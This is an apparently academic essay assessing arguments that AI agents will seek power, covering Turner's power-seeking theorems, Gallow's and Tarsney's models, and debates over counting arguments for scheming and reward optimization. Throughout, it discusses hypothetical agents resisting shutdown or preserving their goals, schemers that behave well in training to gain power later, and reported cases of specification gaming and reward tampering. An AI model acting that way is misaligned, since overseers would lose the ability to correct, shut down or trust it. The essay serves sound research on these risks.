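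In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues do make a claim of the right kind, but as a conjecture: agents that hardly discount the future will tend, if they act optimally, to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad considers two ways to support the conjecture.

The first argument is based on an agent's tendency to keep its options open. An agent might take resources to widen its options and to prevent people from closing them off. Thorstad replies, following Gallow, that an agent might lose options by disempowering people, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. Even an agent that valued its options might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

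The second way appeals to POWER itself. Thorstad makes the same point as the museum example, that an agent better able to achieve its goals may be better able to benefit humanity or save the whales, if those are its goals.

The objection slightly understates the shutdown result, which covers most reward functions, including those of agents with harmless goals. An agent that stops its owners from switching it off has taken some control from them. If the result applied to real systems, it would therefore lend some support to Carlsmith's fourth step.

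In the model, "off" is just a state that the agent enters or avoids, and there is no person who could switch the agent off. People can appear in a Markov decision process only as part of how the environment behaves. To conclude that an agent would resist people, we would have to model their behaviour and work out how the agent could avoid "off". It might have to fight them, or it might only have to do its job well enough that they leave it on.

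### Turner's early correction

Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from POWER alone either. Turner, who writes as TurnTrout on the forum LessWrong, acknowledged this there in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019). He corrected his interpretation of an early version of the theory after the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with it.

One theorem in that version divided a state's POWER among the paths open from it and showed that if one set of paths contributed 2K times as much POWER as another, an optimal agent was at least K times as likely to follow a path in the first set. But calculating a path's contribution requires knowing how often that path is optimal. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological" because both sides depended on the same variable.

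He also gave an example that Shah had suggested. A student can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third and leaves college open for later. Trade school gives the student more power, since all three careers remain possible. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, the best career requires college two times out of three, so the student should go straight there. The detour layout in the 2021 paper's appendix illustrates the same point.

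According to Turner, this example "kills any hope" of a theorem that agents always seek out the future states with the most power. He knew of no mistake in the proofs, but he corrected his explanation of what the theorem meant and softened the language of his earlier post.

### Agents with random desires

Gallow doesn't use POWER. He asks what a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, would do if we knew nothing about her desires. He grants that Sia has desires and that, without careful design, we should treat them as randomly drawn. He thinks both assumptions are open to doubt, since a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do it.

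In Gallow's model, each way the world could go has a number for how well it satisfies Sia. Our uncertainty about each number is symmetric around the same average, and the numbers are independent, so for any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With more options, or with choices that come one after another, he finds three biases.

The first is towards options that leave less to chance. An option with several possible results is worth an average of them, and averages are less often extreme than single results. Suppose desires follow a normal distribution, and Sia can choose one certain result or either of two coin tosses, each with two other possible results. She chooses the certain result about 37 per cent of the time, and each toss about 32 per cent.

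The second bias is towards Sia keeping her desires. Suppose that she will later choose between *a* and *b*, and that if she changes her desires now, she will choose *a*. If she keeps them, she can take whichever she prefers. She may also care whether her desires change, so *a* with new desires counts as a third result. If the values she assigns to the three results have the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

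The third bias is towards options that lead to more choices. If Sia sees a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one, she takes the first only if she prefers it to the other nine, which happens one time in ten.

The last two biases arise for the same reason that states with more options have higher POWER, which is that the best of several draws is better on average than a single draw. Gallow's results therefore partly agree with Turner's, but Gallow doesn't think these biases amount to a drive to dominate.

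"More likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone who has to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. It is also unclear whether the biases favour taking over. A plan to eliminate humanity may leave much to chance, because it depends on how people respond. A future without people may also hold fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us.

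A bias towards more choices need not favour survival. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. There are many plans that start with roulette and only one that starts with the safe option, so she will probably play, even though she has a one-in-six chance of dying each time.

He finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and it might lead Sia to stop people who want to shut her down so they can change her desires. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute this item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

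These results depend partly on what Sia can care about. Gallow lets her have desires about what she does along the way, so she is as likely to dislike gathering resources as to enjoy it. An agent that cared only about final results would have no such dislikes to weigh against the usefulness of resources.

### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney studies agents of that kind and reaches a more positive conclusion. He uses decision trees in which the agent chooses at some points, chance decides at others, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

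Tarsney's "random agent" maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities and gives complete indifference a probability of zero. A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if, for any two situations, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent always chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney defines four ways in which situation A can give more power than situation B.

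| Definition | Condition | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie in the interior of A's set | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of B's lotteries lies in the interior of A's set | Strict |

Suppose that in B each of three outcomes has a chance of 1/3, whatever the agent does. In A the agent can raise any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/4 for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes prefers A and will run some risk to get there. An agent that wants only the first outcome would accept up to a 1/3 chance that trying to reach A leaves it with one of the others for certain.

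These results support some of the older claims about instrumental convergence. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, which a surviving agent could roughly match by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney thinks the case for general resources such as money is weaker, because it assumes they help with every possible end.

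He concedes that real options will rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no definition can rank every pair of situations and still be convergent, even weakly. With three outcomes, his proof compares two situations:

- In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and then has an even chance of each of the other two.
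- In the second, it can raise any one outcome to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others.

An agent that gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third 0 expects 1 from the first situation and 4/5 from the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that gives only one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0 expects 1/2 and 3/5, so it prefers the second. Which situation a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on whether most agents value two of the outcomes or only one, and Tarsney's conditions leave that open. POWER does give every state a number, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals.

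The prediction is stronger when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer can do better, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for three equally likely outcomes would accept almost a 50 per cent risk of the worst one for a chance at absolute power. If it could already expect a utility of 0.9, it would accept less than 10 per cent. So Tarsney thinks convergence is more informative about systems with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may be of little use for predicting how systems behave in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals have no such chance and seeking power usually carries great risks.

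An agent can have absolute power without having power over anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but are so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power must come at least partly at the expense of the others. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

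An AI system might also be averse to seeking power, regardless of what it could gain. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should consider this aversion as likely as an attraction to power. Developers know more than that because they choose the training, and they can try to make the aversion more likely. Carlsmith disputes, as part of his third step, whether they can do so reliably.

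## What "most reward functions" says about a single system

The power-seeking theorems don't model developers or training. Turner and colleagues prove that in every orbit of permuted reward functions, at least as many members favour keeping options open as favour giving them up. Predicting that a particular system will avoid shutdown requires turning that count into a probability and showing that the probability matches the goals training produces.

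### Counts, beliefs and frequencies

In the simplified Pac-Man game, the possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple, which can be ranked in six ways. Suppose a studio trains many players for this game. Half of them end up ranking death first, then the cherry, then the apple, and each of the other five rankings turns up in a tenth of them. Then 60 per cent of the players choose to die, even though only two of the six rankings put death first.

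Someone who knows nothing about the studio might give each ranking a probability of one sixth and conclude that a player has a 2/3 chance of choosing survival. That is a reasonable belief, but it describes the outsider's uncertainty and is a poor forecast of how often players will choose survival. The same is true of a trick coin that always lands the same way up. If you don't know which way, 1/2 is a reasonable probability for heads on the first toss, but a thousand tosses will give either no heads or a thousand.

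The argument from "most reward functions" to a real system therefore involves three separate things: a count over an orbit, someone's probability distribution over goals, and the distribution of goals that a training process produces. Each step between them needs a bridging premise.

Turner and colleagues' 2021 paper concludes that, in environments with the right symmetries, most prior beliefs about an agent's reward function should lead us to expect optimal policies to seek power. "Most" again refers to a count within an orbit, here an orbit of beliefs. If your belief treats all the states alike, permuting the states leaves it unchanged, so it is the only member of its orbit, and the theorem implies that the action that keeps options open is at least as likely to be optimal as the alternative. If your belief favours some states over others, its orbit has several members, and the theorem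 doesn't establish whether yours is in the majority. For example, someone who is 90 per cent sure that the studio's players rank death first should expect them to die, whatever the other beliefs in the orbit imply.

So the first step is sound for anyone whose beliefs really are symmetric. But symmetric over what?

### Dividing up the outcomes

Suppose a programmer changes Pac-Man to record which of ten squares the player dies on, but leaves the ghosts, fruit and maze the same. The game now has twelve outcomes, ten of them deaths, where before it had three outcomes and one death. If we assign different utilities to the outcomes in every possible order, each outcome ranks highest equally often. A death therefore ranks highest in 10/12 of the orderings, up from 1/3.

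The ten deaths should probably count as one, because Pac-Man wouldn't care which square he died on. But that is a claim about what players care about, and it doesn't follow from the count. Someone could make the same argument for counting the cherry and the apple as one.

The action logs that can give every state the same POWER also change how many permutations of the rewards favour each choice. Suppose an agent can switch itself off now, or carry on and later choose between X and Y. There are three endings, and "off" is the best for a third of the permutations of three different rewards. If a log records an action at both steps, even when the agent is already off, "off" splits into two endings that differ only in the log. There are then four endings, and half of the permutations of four different rewards favour switching off.

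The goals Turner had in mind don't depend on the log, so in the new model they assign the same reward to both "off" endings, and switching off is still best for a third of them. Any fixed set of goals therefore leads to the same behaviour in both models. Only the orbit changes. In the larger model, it includes reward functions that depend on what a switched-off agent "did" afterwards.

The critic who raised the problem of the log believed in instrumental convergence, and thought that a tiny addition to the environment couldn't destroy it, so the fault had to lie in this way of measuring it. The problem can also arise without an artificial addition. If physics is deterministic and can be run backwards, a complete description of the present already fixes the whole past, including the agent's actions. The critic proposed weighting each reward function by how likely we are to meet an AI system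 that pursues it, with more weight on simpler ones. Turner agreed that the definition of POWER could use such a distribution, but the prediction would then depend on a view about which goals are likely.

Thorstad turns the dependence on state descriptions into a dilemma. He takes the eight-state layout, in which an agent at Start can go left, go right or go to End, and replaces End with a network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can never leave Dreamland, but within it can move from any state to any other in one step. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either branch, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Three states are enough to match the right-hand branch if the agent can also stay put in each. With 100 such states and independent uniform rewards, an agent that cares only about its long-run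 average reward would settle in Dreamland in at least 96 per cent of cases. Thorstad suggests making the states harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep, so that an agent in Dreamland is about as safe for its owner as one that is switched off.

A defender of the theorems can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland. But then developers can remove the danger just by telling their systems about Dreamland. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it means that the number of states in a region is a poor guide to how agents will treat it. Then we can't infer that agents will avoid shutdown just because the model represents it as a single state.

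The second answer is better, though the defender can still reply to it. Counting one sheep is much like counting another, but the possible futures of an agent that stays in the world differ in ways that goals are often about. On this view, survival is useful because those futures vary, and the number of circles in a diagram is only a stand-in for that variety. This position is sensible and close to what Turner said about the log, but it is an assumption about what AI systems will care about.

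### One agent and her permutations

Thorstad also raises an objection that would apply even if everyone agreed on how to divide up the states. He considers an agent in the eight-state layout who values End at 3, L1 and L2 at 2, R1 and R2 at 1, and the other states at 0. She shuts herself down. Swapping the values of End and R2 gives an agent who goes right, and swapping those of End and L1 gives one who goes left.

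There are 1,680 distinct ways to assign those eight numbers to the states. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown is the best ending in 321 of them, ties for best in 149 and is worse than some other ending in 1,210. That is a large majority against shutdown, but Thorstad calls facts of this kind "motivationally inert". The agent he started with acts on her own values, and what she would do with rearranged values does not affect her.

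He thinks the most natural way to make the count matter is to say that the agent is lucky, because it could easily have had any of the rearranged values, and most of them would have led it to avoid shutdown. If developers had designed or trained it slightly differently, it would probably have avoided shutdown, and if they train many similar agents, many of those will.

Thorstad answers with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but he couldn't easily have had the swapped values, and it is no accident that he doesn't. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of permutations that favour a crime from one in two to 18 in 24, but it hardly changes his chance of having turned out a criminal.

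The example is convincing because we know a lot about how people acquire their values. We know much less about how a superintelligent system would, so Thorstad needs a bridging premise too. He assumes that the system has a significant, though imperfect, capacity to learn values and that developers train it in reasonably well-chosen environments. He admits that it is hard to judge how easily an agent's values could have been different using Turner and colleagues' model, which doesn't include learning. His objection shows that counting reward functions can't settle whether shutdown-seeking systems would be lucky exceptions, but it doesn't settle the question either, because the answer depends on the training.

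### Ignorance as a reason for symmetry

A defender can reply that the count is meant to capture what we should expect before we know anything about training, not to describe training itself. Tarsney justifies his random agent this way. If nothing you know distinguishes one outcome from another, it would be arbitrary to think the agent more likely to value the first over the second, so your distribution over its goals should be symmetric. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI agents will be random "or anything close", and that their values might predictably make them averse to power or make their power harmless. He also notes that people worried about catastrophe don't need precise probabilities, since even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry us.

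The case for this modest position is reasonable, but the odds of survival it gives depend on whether a person is ignorant about three Pac-Man outcomes or twelve.

The argument relies on the principle of indifference, that we should assign equal probability to all possible outcomes when we have no reason to favour any. Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise this principle in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Coins and dice obey it only because people design them to. If we divide the outcomes more finely, and treat every orientation of a die as equally likely, we should expect dice to come to rest on their corners, which they almost never do. If we divide them more coarsely, into "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event has a probability of 1/2.

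*Bertrand's paradox* is a standard illustration. It concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle.

| How we pick the chord | Probability that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| A random point on a random radius, with the chord at right angles to the radius | 1/2 |
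| A random point inside the disc, as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

All three methods spread probability evenly over something, and the question has no answer until we specify a method. A LessWrong post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, applies this to the claim that friendly goals occupy a tiny part of the space of possible goals, and compares that space to a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and the share of goals that look friendly may likewise depend on how we draw the space.

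One commenter replied that there is a fact about how AI systems get their goals, even if we don't know it, and that friendly goals will be rare in almost any space we choose unless we build in very specific information. The author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution repeatedly produces legs. We don't know how hard it is to build a selection process that reliably produces systems that don't kill us.

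In the end the two mostly agreed. The author accepted that counting arguments give some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how developers train systems. The commenter accepted that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the starting odds.

Belrose and Pope discuss a possible repair, which they attribute to the philosopher Michael Huemer. He restricts the principle of indifference to variables that explain other variables. If a network had a slot for its goal and a separate engine that could pursue any goal in the slot, the goal would explain the behaviour, and we could perhaps spread our probability evenly over goals. They doubt that training will produce such networks, because an engine that can serve any goal must carry a lot of information that is useless for its current one, and networks trained as a whole for a task generally do better than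 networks assembled from reusable parts. They think that talking about an AI system's goals is a way of summarizing its behaviour. If they are right, counting possible goals is no better than counting possible behaviours.

### The overfitting parallel

Belrose and Pope point out that counts of possible behaviours have often predicted poorly in machine learning. They are responding to a counting argument, discussed in Joseph Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, about schemers, which are AI systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later. According to the argument, a system that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer could earn it with almost any long-term goal, because behaving well now would serve that goal. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to produce one. We make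 the same inference when we go from "most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown" to "the system we train will probably avoid shutdown".

Belrose and Pope construct an argument of the same form about overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. Networks that do well on new examples must compute fairly specific functions, whereas networks that overfit can do almost anything on them. So more of the possible networks overfit, and we should expect training to produce one that does.

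In one experiment, researchers trained networks to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one of the possible sums to each pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, a number with more than 430 million digits. Of these, 19,999^99,999,008 fit the 992 training examples perfectly, and the share of those that get even half of the remaining sums right is too small to compute with standard tools. Going by this count, practically every trained network should fail on new sums, but the networks in the experiment generalized.

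The counting argument also implies that larger networks should generalize worse than smaller ones, since they can represent more functions that fail. In practice, wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones.

Networks of this kind can learn the bad functions, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by training some with an added reward for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks scored almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on the test. Their parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes, were close to those of the good networks. Ordinary training passed near many of these bad solutions and ended at a solution that got 98.5 per cent of the test examples right. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce errors, is therefore very different from picking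 at random among the functions that fit the training data.

Turner draws the same parallel, with the same addition example, and now includes his own two power-seeking papers among the irrelevant counting arguments. His objection is narrower than that of Belrose and Pope, who consider the principle of indifference invalid in general. He has said he doesn't accept all of their philosophical claims, and he thinks the error is counting the wrong things. None of them concludes that scheming is impossible. Turner concludes that the counting argument gives roughly no evidence that pretraining a language model and then lightly tuning it with human feedback will produce a schemer. This conclusion doesn't cover systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously.

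Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a looser version of the argument more persuasive. He says there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so without some further story about training, the possibility deserves substantial weight. They reply that the same could once have been said of overfitting. But Carlsmith is arguing only that we should take the possibility seriously, and it was quite reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained large networks. One commenter made the related point that researchers worked hard to find methods that avoid overfitting, and nobody yet knows the corresponding methods for scheming.

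The parallel is also imperfect because a network that has failed to learn addition will get the first new sums wrong, whereas a schemer would pass its developers' tests for as long as it thought passing them useful. The success of trained networks on new examples of a familiar kind is therefore good evidence that training doesn't sample functions at random, but much weaker evidence about which of two systems training will favour when both pass the same tests.

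### Counting parameters instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has long argued that training is likely to produce schemers, agreed that counting functions is invalid. But he objected that the overfitting parallel refutes only that misuse of counting. In his view, a valid argument counts the ways of implementing each function, and some functions have far more implementations than others.

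For example, suppose computer files are 1,000 bits long, a program that stores the answers to all the training sums in a table needs 600 bits, and a program containing the general rule for addition needs 100. The remaining bits can be anything, such as comments that the computer ignores. There are then 2^400 files with the table and 2^900 with the rule, so files with the rule are more numerous by a factor of 2^500, even though far more functions fit the training sums than follow the rule on every sum. If we count files this way, we should expect generalization.

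Hubinger illustrated his objection with a standard theoretical version of this idea, the Solomonoff prior, which gives each program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. He admitted he had no airtight proof that schemers would win such a count, and that his arguments relied on many assumptions that could be wrong. He said he had used the Solomonoff prior only because it is simple to reason about, and that he would be happy with a count over the parameters of real networks.

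Turner answered that neither version helps. If Hubinger's argument is about parameters, someone has to estimate how much of a network's parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. Hubinger agrees that we don't understand that space well enough. If the argument is about the Solomonoff prior, Turner considers it weaker than the count over functions, which at least has something to do with neural networks. Another critic added that weighting programs by length is no longer indifference, because it makes a substantive assumption about which programs are likely.

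Turner thinks the share of parameter space that implements a function may be a good approximation of the chance that training finds that function, and he cites some evidence for this. So he and Hubinger agree about what a good counting argument would have to count, but disagree about whether anyone has one. When a critic suggested a more realistic mathematical model of wide neural networks, Hubinger welcomed the idea but warned that it is hard to connect the low-level properties in such a model to a high-level property like deception.

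A critic also asked Hubinger whether the argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe is unsound for the same reason, since it too relies on the claim that most functions of a certain kind have an undesirable property. He replied that instrumental convergence does give meaningful evidence of catastrophe, and that a valid counting argument for it exists but has to count algorithms, not functions. Turner and colleagues' theorems count reward functions. Turning their results into a count of algorithms would require working out which networks avoid shutdown and how much of parameter space those networks take up, and neither side offered an estimate.

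## From optimal policies to trained networks

Applying the power-seeking theorems to a trained network also requires the premise that the optimal policies for a reward function predict what a network trained on it will do. In 2021, Turner and colleagues came close to assuming this from the start when they chose optimal policies as "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo disputed the premise in a long comment thread with Turner, when Turner's results covered only optimal policies. Turner rejected the objection, and later called rejecting it a serious error.

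### Two spherical cows

Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Rewards usually add up over time and depend on simple things the agent can observe, so an agent that has found a way to earn reward can keep earning it as long as it stays safe.

Ngo answered that this depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent planner with no goals yet will probably develop strong instrumental goals if it is trained on a random reward function, while a randomly initialized network trained on the same function will probably get stuck on some mediocre behaviour and never form the concept of a goal. He thought people too often had the planner in mind. Developers choose the rewards throughout training, from the random network to the planner, so they might end up with an intelligent agent that still lacks whatever large-scale ambition requires.

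Turner agreed that the path matters and said he had mostly meant optimal policies. Ngo then said that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. A human who was optimal for reproductive success would have the best possible arrangement of neurons and would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but this doesn't help predict how people behave.

Turner gave two reasons for disagreeing. First, researchers often use algorithms that provably converge on the optimal policy, so anyone whose safety proposal fails at the optimum needs a strong argument that training will stop at a safe policy. Second, optimal behaviour is easier to theorize about than nearly optimal behaviour, so it is the natural place to start.

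Ngo replied that the convergence proofs hardly ever carry over to neural networks. Turner had conceded in a footnote that they cover algorithms that keep a table with an entry for every state, which nobody uses for serious work. Ngo also denied that we have to understand the optimum first. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but he was confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, was not going to take over the world. He then asked Turner to imagine an emulated human in a simulation of our ancestors' environment, and to consider whether it is safe, how we could make it safer, and what happens if we keep selecting for intelligence. He expected the theory of optimal policies to make these questions harder to answer.

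Turner compared himself to someone working out how a spherical cow rolls downhill, and Ngo to someone who objects that real cows aren't spheres. Turner said it is better to start with the sphere and then consider which differences from real cows matter enough to model.

Ngo replied that a model isn't useful just because it is simple. He gave behaviourism as an example of a simple model that left the people who studied it understanding less than before. In his version of the spherical cow analogy, Turner could only make the cow a sphere by giving it infinite weight. The model seemed to predict that the cow would roll downhill, but it actually predicted that the cow would swallow the space around it and the bottom of the hill would fall in. Ngo concluded that in that case nobody should think about spherical cows.

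The infinite weight corresponds to unlimited computation. Ngo called a tabular optimal policy "a cheat sheet" and said it was not skill at a task. Suppose a robot has 100 on/off sensors. It can receive 2^100 different readings, about 10^30, and an optimal policy lists the best action for each. A network with a few million parameters can't store that list, so it has to find patterns that carry over from the readings it was trained on to new ones. The list and the network may agree on a small problem, but they get their answers in different ways, and only the network can make errors that depend on what it learned.

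Turner accepted that researchers should be more critical of their abstractions, and offered an argument that doesn't need optimality. He can't predict how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game, but he can predict that Kasparov won't let Turner force checkmate in two moves. Likewise, nobody can list a superintelligent agent's actions, but if even humans can see that most goals go better when the agent stays on, the agent can see it too. He contrasted this with a bad argument that relies on optimality. Suppose the laws of physics would give godlike powers to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions. Most optimal agents would perform the series at once, but a real agent might never discover it.

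This is a better argument, because it relies on the theorem only for a fact that a limited planner could notice. But it still assumes an agent that has goals and plans to achieve them, and Ngo's last objection was to that assumption. Instrumental convergence concerns what an agent does after training to pursue the goals it has learned, which may look nothing like reward functions. He suggested that networks might easily learn rules of conduct and hardly ever learn to plan towards outcomes. In that case, training on almost any reward function would produce agents that score well and show no instrumental convergence. Turner agreed that this was an important consideration, but he remained highly sceptical that his theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

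In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner called objective maximization an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties we want from a transformative AI system. In a note he later added to the thread with Ngo, he wrote that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that not listening to him "was a serious error and made my work way less impactful".

Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting as statements about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology", meaning the ways an agent could rank outcomes in whatever terms it uses to plan. On this reading, we still have to find out whether a training process produces an agent with any such ranking, and which one.

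### What reward does during training

Turner made his own case for separating a network's goals from its reward function in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, published under the name TurnTrout. His argument starts from what reward does in the training algorithm.

Suppose a robot's network has to choose between left and right, and a single parameter h sets the probability of going right at 1/(1 + e^−h). With h at 0, that probability is 1/2. The robot goes right and receives a reward. A basic policy-gradient algorithm, one of the family that Turner discusses, then increases h by

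step size × reward × (1 − probability of going right)

With a step size of 0.5 and a reward of 1, h rises to 0.25 and the probability to 0.56. With a reward of 2, h rises to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. With a reward of 0, nothing changes. The reward sets the size of the update, and nothing in the network has to represent it, let alone want it. Turner therefore compares reward to a learning rate that varies from one example to the next. (Widely used algorithms such as PPO multiply by how much better things went than expected, but the point is the same.)

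In Turner's main example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press updates the robot, strengthening whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognizing trash and moving towards it. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened thoughts about the button and pressing it would make the robot stop caring about trash.

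Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Training also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects.

He also thinks the convergence theorems don't help, because they assume a learner that tries everything. If our brains worked that way, each of us would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take drugs that were rewarding enough. An AI system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

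In a September 2023 note, Turner narrowed the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't learn a model of the environment to plan with. He grants that AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computation, would maximize reward, but he thinks no real training process has AIXI as its limit.

Counting reward functions, as the power-seeking theorems do, is therefore not the same as counting trained networks' goals. Rewarding trash in the bin and rewarding a clean floor could train identical networks if the two always occurred together in training. One reward function could also train two networks with different goals, as in the red object example.

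But the essay relies on instrumental convergence rather than refuting it. The robot leaves the button alone partly because pressing it would change its goals, and protecting one's goals is on Bostrom's list of convergent means. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot would probably still want to control the button, to stop anyone from changing its values. The robot would then be seeking power even though it wasn't seeking reward.

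### How Turner now describes his papers

The abstract of Turner's 2022 work changed between versions. In his dissertation, Turner wrote that real agents will not be "perfectly optimal". In the conference version, he and Tadepalli wrote that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal". They also added a footnote explaining that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely for a trained agent's goals. There they cited the 2022 essay for the point that reward changes how a network generalizes but doesn't ensure that the network will optimize reward outside the training distribution.

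Turner's informal comments are harsher. In a later post as TurnTrout, he wrote that the 2021 paper makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target "super strongly". He had put off publicizing the 2022 paper because he feared it would encourage the same confusion, though he still thinks the paper is informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as how many diamonds a choice leads to. In a warning at the top of one of his own posts on power-seeking, he calls the idea that reward functions specify goals a misconception.

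In his 2024 essay against counting arguments, Turner blamed the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers, and wrote that because of it "I personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". The 2021 proofs are still correct, but he has withdrawn a view about what they are good for.

### The case for expecting reward-seekers

Ngo thought that Turner's 2022 essay overstated its case. He said he had come to a similar view some time before, and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed. The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed with the essay's substance, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, as *when is reward ever the optimization target* recounts.

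Other critics say Turner's argument covers a narrow class of systems that doesn't include language models. If a network generalizes well enough and its input describes the current goal, it can pursue that goal even though its training algorithm never plans. A more capable network may also be more likely to learn a goal close to the reward, since that goal fits all the training data.

They also argue that rewards almost never match tasks exactly. A person who grades a model's answers will sometimes approve a bad one. A model that learns what the grader approves of will then earn more reward than one that learns to do the task, without first having to discover a reward button. This argument is the most convincing of the three because it describes a pressure that ordinary training exerts. But that pressure could produce either a model that aims at approval or one with habits that happen to please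 graders, and the two could behave identically in training.

In a later defence, TurnTrout separates two things that people call reward hacking. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing out the expected answers to a program's tests instead of writing the program. In reward optimization, a system pursues the reward signal for its own sake. He says that specification gaming is common in leading models, but that almost all the observed cases are only specification gaming. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers tried to lead Claude by small steps towards modifying its own reward function, and Claude modified it in 8 of 33,000 trials.

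That is good evidence about tampering and weaker evidence about motives, as Turner admits. A model can choose actions because they earn reward without tampering with the reward function, and nobody has a reliable test for that motive. When a model writes about getting a higher reward, the phrase may refer to doing well, or it may be repeated from text about AI systems in the training data.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a network would develop other goals before it learned anything about reward. But the text used to pretrain language models discusses reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. That text also describes clever AI systems as seeking reward, and the models may learn to imitate them. He still predicts that standard training won't spontaneously produce reward optimizers. The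 prediction would fail only if a trained system, without having been told or specially trained to, interfered with its reward signal to raise it instead of completing the task, more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks.

The dispute has limited bearing on power-seeking, because an agent that wanted reward and an agent that wanted clean floors would both usually lose by being switched off, if they planned far enough ahead. So someone who wants to apply the theorems has to show that training produces an agent that plans to achieve some lasting goal, whether or not that goal is reward. Turner himself worries about people who deliberately turn AI systems into agents and give them large projects.

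### Is stronger training more retargetable?

The theorem about retargetable decision-makers doesn't assume that agents are optimal. To apply it to training, Turner and Tadepalli must instead assume that better training algorithms are more retargetable, meaning that changing the reward function redirects the trained agent more reliably.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that a good algorithm is useful because people can apply it to many tasks. Suppose the designer moves a reward of 1 in *Montezuma's Revenge* from the starting state to the state where the player has beaten the game. Any reasonable algorithm will train a player to stay put before the change, but only one that explores well will train a player to win after it. They infer that the agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn complicated sequences of actions, and that once training is good enough, trained agents will tend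 to seek power.

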